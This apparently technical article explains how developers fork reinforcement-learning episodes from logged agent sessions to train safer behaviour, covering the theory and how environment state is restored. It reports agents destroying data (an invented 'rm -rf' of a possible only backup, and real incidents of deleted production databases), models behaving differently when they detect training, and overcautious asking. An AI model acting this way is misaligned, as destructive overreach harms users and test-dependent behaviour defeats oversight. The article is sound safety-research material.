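# Forking Agent Training Episodes from Logged Production Trajectories

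## What it means to fork a training episode from a logged session

To fork a training episode from a logged session, a developer takes the record of a session in which an AI agent worked for a real user, rebuilds the situation at a chosen step, and has a model continue from there many times. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the better attempts. AI companies already have the two main things required, which are stored records of real use and the machinery of reinforcement learning. The method is attractive for safety because developers can use a dangerous situation that arose once in real use as the starting point for thousands of attempts.

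### Agents, session logs and reinforcement learning

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. A program runs the model in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as running a command. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop continues, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call.

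The session log stores the messages, tool calls and tool results of one such session, along with any metadata the program kept. The deployed policy is the model version that was serving users at the time ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions). The model in training may well be a later version.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a procedure gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For an agent, an attempt is a whole run of the loop, also called a rollout or an episode. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) explains that each rollout needs its own workspace because tool calls change files and leave programs running, and later steps depend on those changes.

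A common training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces a group of rollouts from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares each one with the group's average. Older methods train a second model to predict what reward to expect; here the average does that job. The score that drives the update, the advantage, is

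$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Some versions leave out the division.) Take eight rollouts, six with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure one of −1.73. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in the six and lowers it for the two. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, a weakness that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points out.

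Everything in a group depends on the shared start. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *MiRL* that standard recipes for training agents begin every rollout at step zero of a task. Forking instead starts rollouts partway through a session that has already happened.

### A running example

Suppose a developer runs a small web service and asks a coding agent to free 50 GB on a nearly full disk. After looking around, the agent starts a background job at step 22 to compress old log files. The invented excerpt below starts at step 37, while the job is still running.

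| Step | Command | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | `df -h /data` | 300G total, 291G used, 9G free |
| 38 | `du -sh /data/*` | 212G pg_old, 61G builds, 14G logs |
| 39 | `ls -l /data/pg_old` | base.tar and a folder named wal, last changed 11 weeks ago |
| 40 | `cat /etc/cron.d/backup` | nightly at 02:00, run /opt/backup.sh, target /mnt/backup |
| 41 | `rm -rf /data/pg_old` | (no output) |

The last command, step 41, deletes a directory and its contents without asking for confirmation. The directory looks like an old copy of a database. Step 40 found a schedule for a nightly backup to `/mnt/backup`, but the log doesn't show whether the backup job works or whether `/mnt/backup` holds anything. If `/mnt/backup` is empty, step 41 destroyed the only backup.

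Accidents like this do happen. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misread a routine task and wiped a rental management platform's live database and all its backups, taking the platform down for 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* covers an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

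### From the log to a training update

The developer first finds a session to fork. Destructive commands are easy to search for, but finding subtler lapses requires reading the log. Tian and colleagues, who work with benchmark tasks rather than real users, have a second language model read each run and flag the steps likely to lead to failure.

The fork point is the step at which the new episode starts, and step 41 is the natural choice here. The user's request and steps 1 to 40 become the prefix, the history that the model receives, and the model writes its own step 41. A different fork point would train different behavior. A fork at step 30 leaves more room for a different route, but many of the new attempts will never reach `pg_old`. A fork at step 42 is too late to save the directory, but it could train the model to admit the loss.

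Restoring the model's context, the text in front of it at the fork point, is usually the easy part. In Codex each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, as Bolin explains, so cutting the record off after step 40 gives the right text if the record includes the instructions and tool definitions as well as the messages. Long sessions are harder because once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. A developer who forks after that point and feeds the model the full original conversation gives it a context that the deployed policy never had.

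Then the developer has to restore the environment state, which is everything outside the model that affects what happens next, including files, running processes, databases, remote services, permissions and the time. Ideally, the developer has a snapshot, a copy saved while the session ran. Without one, command replay runs the logged commands again in a fresh environment. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds code repositories this way. If neither method works, inferred reconstruction fills the gaps from clues in the log, usually with a language model's help. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful restoration as one where every fixed series of actions has the same distribution of outcomes from the restored state as from the original. This standard is hard to meet for the invented server, because command replay needs the disk as it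 was at step zero, and a user's server, unlike a benchmark task, does not come with a clean copy of its starting state.

Once both halves are in place, the model produces its continuations, the new steps after the fork point. If there are eight, each needs its own copy of the server, since a deletion in one would otherwise remove the directory for the other seven. Huang and colleagues calculate that, at 4 GB per workspace, the copies for a batch of 256 rollouts take up a terabyte of memory.

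Two of the eight continuations repeat the deletion. The other six list the contents of `/mnt/backup`, find it empty and clear out old builds instead. A simple scoring rule gives 1 to a continuation that frees 50 GB and leaves at least one good backup, and 0 to any other. This rule can reward luck, because if the rebuilt `/mnt/backup` had contained a good copy, a model that deleted `pg_old` without checking would have scored 1. To prevent this kind of error, Tian and colleagues reward a rollout only if the task's tests pass and a judge model also finds that the rollout avoided the specific misbehaviour.

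The update then works as in the GRPO example above, with six advantages of +0.58 and two of −1.73. It should train the model only on text the model wrote. *CriticSearch* (2025), on agents that use a search engine, excludes search results from training for this reason. Forking also calls for prefix masking, which removes the prefix from the training loss. Without it, a good ending would also reinforce steps 1 to 40, including any carelessness that led up to step 41.

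### Two things to fork

The walk-through copies both the text given to the model and the world it acts on. Copying the text does not copy the world, which is easy to miss because developer tools use the word "fork" for the text alone. Anthropic explains in its documentation for agent developers that a stored session holds the conversation but not the file system, and that forking a session branches only the conversation history. If a forked agent edits a file, the edit is visible in every other session in the same directory.

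If we fork the example this way on the original server after the session has ended, the model receives a history in which `pg_old` takes up 212 GB. Its command to inspect the directory fails because the directory was removed at step 41. From then on, the model is in a situation that never existed, and whatever training reinforces there has little to do with the decision that mattered.

File checkpoints only partly solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the state of edited files before each user prompt and can roll them back, but Anthropic warns that the checkpoints cover only changes made with the agent's own editing tools. They don't cover changes made by shell commands such as `rm`. Even a full copy of the disk would miss the compression job from step 22, which is running in memory and still changing files. A sound fork therefore has to pair the context with files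 and running processes from the same moment. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that does this.

Huang and colleagues point out that restoring a workspace cannot undo effects outside it. If `/mnt/backup` sits on a remote storage service, the training environment needs a stand-in for that service. Otherwise, eight experimental continuations will operate on a customer's real backups.

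### Why safety training wants this

Dangerous moments are rare, and group-based training learns little from rare events. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if agents destroy the only backup in one out of 10,000 clean-up sessions, and each group has eight rollouts from step zero, about one group in 1,250 will contain the mistake. If the rollouts instead start at step 41, and the model makes the mistake there one time in four, nine groups in ten will contain both good and bad continuations, which the algorithm needs. The gain depends on the model still being prone to the error at that point. If it errs there only one time in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred is mixed, and most of the advantage is lost.

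Developers also write dangerous situations by hand or have a language model generate them, but these can be unrealistic. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports that generated workspaces tend to be small and tidy, whereas the danger on the invented server comes from clutter: an ambiguous name, a stale directory, a backup job that nobody has checked. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of the coding-tool company Cursor says that a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. OpenAI similarly says that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to models that behave differently because they are being tested. A model that is careful only when its environment looks fake has not learned what safety training is meant to teach. Forked sessions should reduce this problem, but only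 to the extent that the rebuilt environment is convincing.

### Neighbouring methods

Logs have other uses in AI development, and evidence about those uses does not necessarily apply to forking. The oldest is imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the logged actions. A developer could remove the deletion logged at step 41 or replace it with a better action, but the model would still be copying someone else's action without learning from the results of its own.

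Logs can also be used only for testing, without changing the model's parameters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes the opening parts of recent real conversations, has an unreleased model write the next response, and counts the misbehaviour to forecast how common it will be after release. This also requires less of the environment, because a single response can be judged on its text, while a thirty-step continuation needs an environment that responds to the model's commands.

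The opposite approach is to learn directly on live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor deploys new versions of its coding model and turns users' reactions into rewards. The environment is fully real, so an exploratory attempt that deletes something does real damage.

Research so far covers separate parts of the path from a real user's session, through a rebuilt mid-session state, to a safety-training update. OpenAI's forecasting study starts from real users' conversations but uses them only for testing. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds real users' workspaces, also for testing, but only as they stood before the session began. Tian and colleagues train from the middle of sessions, but those sessions are benchmark runs.

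### Four difficulties

Whether the pieces can be joined depends on four difficulties, all of which show up on the invented server.

One problem is missing state. As Shi and colleagues stress, real logs contain the results of tool calls but not complete copies of the user's workspace, so the log shows only what the agent looked at. The agent never looked inside `/mnt/backup`, and whether step 41 was a disaster depends on what was there. A developer who rebuilds the server has to find that information elsewhere or make it up.

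Another is limited coverage. Coverage is the extent to which the logged states include those in which the trained model must behave well. The logs contain only states that the deployed policy reached. A newer model with different habits may get into trouble in states that no earlier session reached, and training on a thousand forks from disk clean-ups may do little to help it there.

The third is divergence after the fork. Once a continuation departs from the log, the recorded results no longer apply. Listing `/mnt/backup` is an off-log step, meaning that the log does not contain its true result. The result must come from the rebuilt environment or from a tool simulator, a language model that writes what a call would probably have returned. In the example, the reward depends on that one result, so if it is wrong, training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

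The last is consent. For its forecasting study, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations with identifying information removed, and only from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. Forking requires more than the conversation. To rebuild the server, the developer would want the contents of `pg_old`, which are the records of the web service's own customers, who never used the agent or agreed to have their data used this way.

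## Theory: what starting from logged states can and cannot teach

Forking changes where episodes start, which changes the objective that reinforcement learning optimises. A model can become excellent at finishing sessions from step 41 and still be mediocre at handling sessions from the beginning. Most of the theory concerns when success from logged states carries over to full sessions.

### Two objectives

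Ordinary training maximises the expected reward of an episode that begins with a user's request:

$$J_{\text{start}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here D is the distribution of requests, π is the model in training, y is the episode that follows from request x, and r is the reward. Forked training maximises something else:

$$J_{\text{fork}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)}\,[\,r(h,y)\,]$$

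Now h is a prefix together with its environment state, y is only the continuation, and μ is the distribution of fork points. For the disk clean-up agent, the ordinary objective averages over all clean-up requests, nearly all of them uneventful, while the forked objective averages over fork points like step 41.

The deployed policy and the developer both determine μ, because the developer can pick only states the policy reached. Li and colleagues, who fork a model's own training runs rather than user sessions, point out that their rule for choosing steps produces a "selector-weighted objective". By the same logic, a developer who searches the logs for `rm -rf` partly determines what the model will be good at.

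Kakade and Langford (2002) note in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that a policy optimal in every state maximises both objectives, wherever the episodes start. But real models are not optimal in every state, and the best policy a given model can represent for one objective may do badly on the other.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more practical result for mathematics problems. It adds the objective for whole problems to the objective for problems with part of a solution already filled in, and shows that any policy that maximises the sum also maximises the whole-problem objective. The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that the model could represent a single optimal policy that would have written all those solutions. Safety forks deliberately break this assumption, because the sessions worth forking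 are mostly the ones that went wrong. An ideal agent might have looked inside `/mnt/backup` at step 12, and so never reached step 41 without knowing what was there. Training on step 41 may still be a good idea, but the theorem no longer rules out worse performance elsewhere.

### Why the update skips the prefix

Suppose the fork point is step k. The deployed policy chose the actions before k, and the model in training, with parameters θ, chooses the rest. The probability of the whole forked episode is

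$$p_\theta = \mu(h)\;\prod_{t=k}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, and P gives the chances of each response from the environment. The standard way to improve an expected reward is to follow the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Neither μ nor P depends on θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

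$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{fork}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A \sum_{t=k}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

with A the advantage of the continuation. The sum begins at k. Prefix masking is therefore just the correct gradient of the forked objective. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, use the same masked sum to train coding agents on benchmark tasks.

The derivation also explains why forked training counts as on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from actions it chose itself. The model chose every action from step k onward. It did not write the prefix, but it reads the prefix as input, like a user's request, so training does not need to correct for who wrote it.

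In the plainest form of GRPO, leaving out the mask would do little harm, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all eight rollouts share steps 1 to 40, their contributions to the update on those steps cancel. But they no longer cancel if the software divides each rollout's contribution by its length, caps large updates, or discards rollouts that timed out, and training code commonly does at least one of these.

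To train on the prefix as well, a developer would have to correct for the fact that another policy generated it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) shows that the exact correction multiplies together, for every token so far, the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Rollouts often run past 10,000 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, the product is about 0.00005 if each token is 0.1% less likely under the new model than under the old one, and about 22,000 if each is 0.1% more likely. The usual shortcut of correcting each token separately made off-policy training unstable in the paper's experiments and sometimes caused it to collapse.

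Masking avoids all this because the agent learns nothing from the prefix. But this also means that a fork at step 41 cannot directly teach the agent that it should have checked the backup at step 12. To teach that, the developer has to fork earlier.

### Earlier ways of learning from logged decisions

Long before language-model agents, developers of recommendation systems had logs full of decisions and wanted better policies out of them. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe the problem at YouTube. The logs show how viewers reacted to the videos that earlier versions of the system recommended, and nothing about the videos it passed over. Simulating viewers realistically was not feasible. So they reweighted the logged events to resemble what the new policy would have produced. The full weight for an event at step t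 is

$$\omega_t = \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

where β is the old policy and d measures how often a policy reaches a state. The left factor corrects for how often the new policy would be in this situation, the middle one for the action it would take there, and the right one for everything it would do afterwards. When the policies differ much, these weights swing wildly. Chen and colleagues kept only the middle factor and accepted some bias in return for stability.

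*Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Mandel, Liu and colleagues, turns the log itself into a simulator. It sorts recorded outcomes into queues, one for each combination of state and action. When the algorithm under test takes an action, the simulator returns the next outcome from the matching queue. The simulation ends when that queue is empty. Every outcome is real, but the method needs situations that recur. On the invented server, the simulation would end when the agent first listed `/mnt/backup`, because no logged session contains that action in that state.

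The alternative is to train a model of the environment, which can always return a result, though the result may be wrong. Mandel and colleagues warn that the model's errors can grow at least with the square of the simulation's length. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) tries a compromise in which a neural network groups similar observations so that they can share a queue. In a five-by-five grid world, this simulation lasted a median of 16 training epochs, with an error of 0.20 against real learning curves. Cruder groupings lasted all 50 epochs but were less accurate, with errors between 1.1 and 1.5.

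Learning from a fixed log has a similar limit. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) proves that a suitably conservative algorithm can, in certain settings, find roughly the best policy within the states and actions the data covers. If every logged agent in a given situation deleted the directory, the log contains no evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

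Forking gets the result of a new action by running it in a rebuilt environment. In the YouTube formula, the middle and right factors both become one, because the current model chooses every action after the fork. The left factor remains, because old behaviour still determines which situations training starts from.

### Restart distributions

Kakade and Langford studied this remaining factor under the name of the restart distribution, a fixed distribution of states from which the learner may begin. They did so because an agent trained in the ordinary way learns very little about states it seldom visits. In one of their examples, an agent must cross a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead backwards. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs around 10^15 steps to reach the goal, and it has no signal to learn from until then.

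Another example has only two states, and the agent at first spends 20% of its time in one of them. As it learns to stay in the other, that share falls as low as one in ten million. Learning in the rarely visited state nearly stops, and performance plateaus for a long time. A developer can expect something similar with hazards, since an agent may meet them even less often in training as it gets better at routine work.

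Starting episodes in the neglected states fixes this. Setlur and colleagues prove that on some problems, ordinary training needs a number of attempts exponential in the length of the solution, while training from prefixes needs only polynomially many. The model learns the last steps first and then works backwards. Again, the proof relies on prefixes from correct solutions.

How good the final policy is depends on which restart states the developer has. Kakade and Langford's bound, in the notation above, is

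$$J_{\text{start}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{start}}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The left side is how far the trained policy π falls short of the best policy π*. On the right, ε is the average improvement still available from choosing better actions in the states π visits when it starts from μ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and 1/(1−γ) works roughly like episode length. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) calls the last factor the distribution mismatch coefficient, which is the most by which the restart distribution under-represents any state the best policy visits, expressed as a ratio.

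Suppose there are just two kinds of moment, routine and dangerous, and the best policy spends 1% of its time in dangerous ones.

| | Best policy | Rarely start in danger | Half and half | Only hazard forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine moments | 99% | 99.99% | 50% | 0% |
| Dangerous moments | 1% | 0.01% | 50% | 100% |
| Mismatch coefficient | | 100 | about 2 | infinite |

To see why the coefficient matters, suppose training stops once the average error over the starting states is 0.001. If dangerous moments make up 0.01% of the starts, the model could be wrong in every one of them and add only 0.0001 to the average. If they make up half the starts, its error rate on them cannot exceed 0.002. The last column shows the opposite problem, where a model that trains only on hazards has no guarantee for routine work, although continuations that return to routine steps will reduce this problem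 in practice.

Agarwal and colleagues show that simple gradient methods cannot avoid depending on this coefficient, even with exact gradients. The natural policy gradient, a more elaborate method, avoids this dependence in small problems where every state has its own parameters. When states share parameters, as they do in a language model, the dependence returns, with the coefficient multiplied by the model's fitting error.

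The guarantee weakens as the coefficient grows, and there is no guarantee if the coefficient is infinite. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that the coefficient is finite only if the restart distribution gives some weight to every state that matters. The result closest to forking is in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which restarts a text generator from random points in a stored dataset. It proves that the trained model does at least about as well as any policy that the dataset covers. Feeding in the partial text is enough to restore a text generator's whole state, but restarting an agent also requires restoring its files and processes.

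Taken literally, this theory is of no use for language-model agents, because no two server sessions match word for word and almost any state a new model reaches has zero weight in the logs. Models generalise between similar situations, and theory can account for some of this. Where a policy's value depends linearly on a set of features, the result from Agarwal and colleagues requires starting states that span the features, rather than every state. But nobody can list the features for a language model. The coefficient is useful for thinking about coverage, but nobody can calculate it from a real set of logs.

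*Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page that traces this line of research, lists Kakade and Langford's result as also assuming an oracle for the optimal state distribution, meaning a source of the states that the best policy would visit. Session logs come from the deployed policy instead. A careful agent would often find the backup empty, tell the user, and receive the reply "delete it anyway", but the logs contain no such state if the deployed agent never checks the backup.

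### Rare states and rare mistakes

Suppose a hazard occurs once in 20,000 episodes and training uses groups of 16. When episodes begin from the usual starting state, about one group in 1,250 encounters the hazard. If the model then makes the dangerous mistake 5% of the time, only about one group in 25,000 contains that mistake. If all 16 episodes instead fork from a logged state at the hazard, every one of them encounters it.

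A group still teaches nothing if all its rewards are equal. Zhu and colleagues give the probability that a group of N attempts, each with success probability p, contains both successes and failures:

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

For N = 16 it works out as follows.

| How often the model errs at the hazard | Groups with both outcomes | Continuations needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 16 |
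| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

Forking lets training start in the rare state, but the bad action may still be rare there. At an error rate of 0.1%, a group of forked episodes is nearly 20,000 times more likely to catch an error than a group with ordinary starts, but it needs about 700 episodes for an even chance of catching one. The remaining errors may matter a great deal. Over 100 million sessions the hazard arises about 5,000 times, so an error rate of 0.1% means about five destroyed backups, compared with 250 at 5%.

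Groups that contain both successes and failures also differ in how useful they are. One measure Zhu and colleagues use is the number of success-failure pairs. A group of 16 attempts with one failure has 15 such pairs, while an evenly split group has 64. At a 5% failure rate, about two thirds of the mixed groups contain exactly one failure. To make the split more even, Zhu and colleagues adjust the prefix that new attempts start from. When a model nearly always succeeds at a task, they replay part of one of its failed attempts and lengthen the replay until about half the new attempts fail.

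For a safety fork, this would mean moving the fork point closer to the mistake. On the invented server, it can't move any closer because step 41 is already the last moment before the deletion. If the model almost always behaves well there, the developer needs a hazard that is harder to avoid.

Repeated continuations also can't replace a variety of hazards. A million logged sessions would contain about 50 hazards of this frequency. If the developer runs 1,000 continuations from each, the resulting 50,000 episodes still cover only those 50 hazards, on 50 servers with 50 users, so a model could learn the quirks of those cases.

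### States that no log contains

A hazard that never appears in the logs may still occur in later sessions. If it occurs with probability p in each session, the chance that none of N independent sessions contains it is (1−p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives p of about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero. If a developer has logged a million sessions without the hazard, it could still occur about three times per million sessions, or 300 times in the next 100 million.

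Even that figure is optimistic. It depends on sessions being independent, but thousands of them may come from one company that arranges its servers in one way. It also depends on the developer having been able to recognise the hazard in the log. And it applies only to the policy that produced the logs and the users it served at the time.

The last assumption fails as soon as training works. Suppose the agent learns from forks at step 41 never to delete an old database copy. It still has to free 50 GB, so it might upload `pg_old` to cloud storage, sometimes to a public account. The deployed policy deleted such directories, so it never leaked one, and the logs contain no example to fork from.

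Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse what happens when a model trains on states that another policy visited, in this case an expert it learns to imitate. If the model errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting on its own, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it makes more. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is ten mistakes per session, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

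Forked training is less affected than imitation by the mismatch between the states seen in training and those seen in real use, because after the fork the model chooses its own actions and learns from their results. The mismatch remains in the prefix, since the model practises recovering from the deployed policy's first 40 steps but in real use will have to continue from its own.

### Widening the set of starting states

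Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, addresses this problem by collecting new data repeatedly. In each round, the current learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the learner is retrained on all the data so far. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T rather than T², if the expert could recover quickly from any one error. The equivalent for forking is to release the new model, log its sessions, fork those, and repeat.

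Fresh logs include the states that a new model creates, such as the public cloud account, but they record a leak only after somebody's data has leaked. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash harms nobody. The condition about recovery also matters, because an expert who takes over after step 41 cannot bring back `pg_old`. Each release restarts the count for the rule of three, because a million clean sessions with the old version provide little evidence about the new one.

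Longer continuations reach new states without putting users at risk. A fork at step 30 gives the model eleven steps to reach a dangerous state through its own actions, but the dangerous decision becomes rare again. If one continuation in five reaches that decision and the model errs there 5% of the time, the error rate per continuation is 1%, and the share of useful groups drops from 56% to 15%. The rebuilt environment must also respond correctly to more steps that are not in the log.

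A developer can also perturb the prefix, for instance by renaming the directory, putting a corrupt file in `/mnt/backup` or changing the user's instructions. This turns one logged hazard into many variants and discourages the model from memorising a particular server. The variants are still limited to changes that somebody thought of making to a real situation. Perturbation can also make the environment inconsistent, such as when the directory has a new name on disk but the old one in the recorded output of step 38.

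Synthetic starts are the only option for hazards that no session has come near. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing restart states from prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go, which is roughly what an experienced engineer does when writing a test scenario. Only this approach could cover the "delete it anyway" moment before any deployed agent is careful enough to reach it. But invented workspaces tend to be tidier than real ones, so it loses much of what made logs attractive. A sensible mixture would use all of these approaches, though it would still miss any state that did not come from the logs, the model's own exploration or the developers' imagination.

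### When danger becomes common

Adding hazards to training also makes danger appear more common. This matters because the model often can't tell a dangerous directory from a worthless one, and the best action then depends on how likely the directory is to be dangerous.

Suppose one in 1,000 old-looking directories in real use is the only copy of something valuable. Asking the user before deleting carries a penalty of 1, and destroying an only copy carries a penalty of 200. Deleting without asking then has an expected penalty of 0.2, so the agent should go ahead. In a training set where half the directories are only copies, the expected penalty is 100, and the agent should always ask. Now suppose the agent also notices a clue that is four times as common among only copies as among other directories. The clue raises the probability of an only copy from 50% to 80% in training, but from 0.1%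 to 0.4% in real use, which is still below the 0.5% at which asking becomes worthwhile. A model that learned its odds from the forks will therefore ask users about directories it should just delete.

Whether this caution is excessive, though, depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If an only copy is worth 10,000 units, the agent should ask in both settings. Checking is also usually easier than asking, since listing `/mnt/backup` takes a second and interrupts nobody. If the environment lets the agent investigate and the reward still requires it to free the disk space, training should teach it to check first rather than refuse.

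The obvious correction is to mix in ordinary starts. Kakade and Langford propose blending the restart distribution with the real one, and Setlur and colleagues' summed objective does the same. This protects routine performance but does less for the ambiguous cases, because ordinary clean-ups seldom contain an old database directory, whether needed or not. For those cases, the developer needs forks from similar-looking sessions in which the old directory was rubbish and should be deleted.

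Choosing how many look-alikes to include is partly a choice about how much mistakes on hazards should count relative to mistakes on look-alikes. Under plain policy gradients, starting episodes from a hazard 10,000 times as often as it occurs in production has the same effect as multiplying every reward there by 10,000. A developer could cancel this by weighting hazard groups down to their real frequency, but then the hazard would again have almost no influence on training, which is the problem forking was meant to solve.

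The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, by contrast, cancels the size of the gap between rewards when a group has only two possible rewards. A group in which the wrong choice loses 200 units updates the model no more strongly than one in which it loses 1. If the model cannot tell hazards from look-alikes, training then favours whichever action is right in more of the forks, almost regardless of how large the losses from errors are. The updates roughly balance when half the forks are hazards and half are look-alikes, but with 999 look-alikes for every hazard, as in real use, the model learns to delete, even if the one lost copy was worth 10,000 units.

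## Restoring state from snapshots and replayed commands

A developer can recover the exact state at a fork point from a snapshot or, if the logged commands lead to the same state a second time, by command replay. Snapshots are now accurate and fairly cheap, but somebody has to take them before anyone knows which sessions will matter. Command replay needs less foresight, but when Tian and colleagues checked it strictly, it failed for two thirds of their benchmark prefixes. The measurements so far come from containers that researchers controlled, not from real users' machines. (A container is a closed-off set of files and processes that starts from an image, a fixed copy of its initial files.)

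### What has to be restored

| Part of the state | On the invented server | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input | The instructions, the request and steps 1 to 40 | The program running the agent shortened or reformatted the history |
| Files | `pg_old` and the contents of `/mnt/backup` | Nobody has a copy from before step 41 |
| Processes and memory | The compression job from step 22 | The job is missing, or starts again from the beginning |
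| Services | A local database, remote backup storage | The remote data has changed since the session |
| Clock and randomness | `pg_old` is 11 weeks old, the backup runs at 02:00 | Months later, the same directory looks much older |
| Permissions | Whether the agent may read `/mnt/backup` | A password has expired, or the copy runs with full rights |

The last two rows are easy to forget. If a developer forks the session three months later without setting the clock back, `pg_old` is 11 weeks old in the prefix but about 24 weeks old in a new listing. If the rebuilt server gives the agent administrator rights that the original agent lacked, training may teach it to rely on an inspection that would fail in real use.

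A model's exact input is hard to recover from a chat log. The input consists of tokens, which are numbered chunks of text, and the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026), which describes the training of an office-work model called Occamy-1.0, reports that converting tokens to text and back can change them. It also reports that the template that formats messages can render old messages differently on a later turn, and that the program running the agent can leave internal content out of the log. The team therefore sends every model call through a proxy that records the input tokens, output tokens and model version.

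Programs such as Codex also shorten the history of long sessions. The Accio Team records each such rewrite explicitly, with its type, the model's input before and after, and the origin of any summary. If the history changes without a declared rewrite, the team keeps the episode for auditing but does not train on it. Xu and colleagues' set-up for τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service dialogues, saved neither the context at the steps where it shortened the history nor the summaries. They could not reconstruct what the model had read, so they left the benchmark out of one of their analyses. Running the summariser again would not have helped much, since it would probably have written a different summary.

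The model itself needs no snapshot, because everything it carries from one step to the next can be recomputed from the tokens. Zhou and colleagues rebuild the model's internal cache this way when a model server crashes.

### What a snapshot captures

Zhou and colleagues compare common tools for saving an agent's work, each of which misses part of it. Git keeps committed source code but not untracked files, build products or installed packages. A file-system snapshot keeps every file the container has changed but no running programs. CRIU, a Linux tool, saves running processes and their memory but not the files. On the invented server, a file-system snapshot alone would lose the compression job, and a process checkpoint alone would resume the job without its output file.

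The file copy and the memory copy must come from the same moment. If the file copy is ten seconds newer, the compression job resumes from a position that no longer matches its output file, and corrupts it. Belayer, a system by Zhou and colleagues, avoids this by waiting until a command has returned and then freezing every process in the container. It copies the changed files, uses CRIU to save the processes, and marks the snapshot as usable only when both copies are complete and linked to the model's context at that step. To restore, it starts a new container from the original image and installs the saved files before resuming the processes, so that the files are in the same state as when the processes were frozen.

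The end of a command is the right time to take a snapshot because the model's context matches the environment. Halfway through step 41, part of `pg_old` would be gone, but the model's history would still end at step 40. The end of a command is also convenient because the container has little to do while the model writes its next step.

Zhou and colleagues tested the mechanism by scheduling 600 crashes at arbitrary times while containers ran short scripts that changed files, permissions, memory and the state of a random-number generator. Seven crashes came after the script had finished. In the other 593, the recovered run ended with the same files and program state as an undisturbed one, although 63 of these runs had to start over because no snapshot was ready. This is good evidence that the method works in principle, but each script had only six actions, and a production server with a busy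 database is a much harder case.

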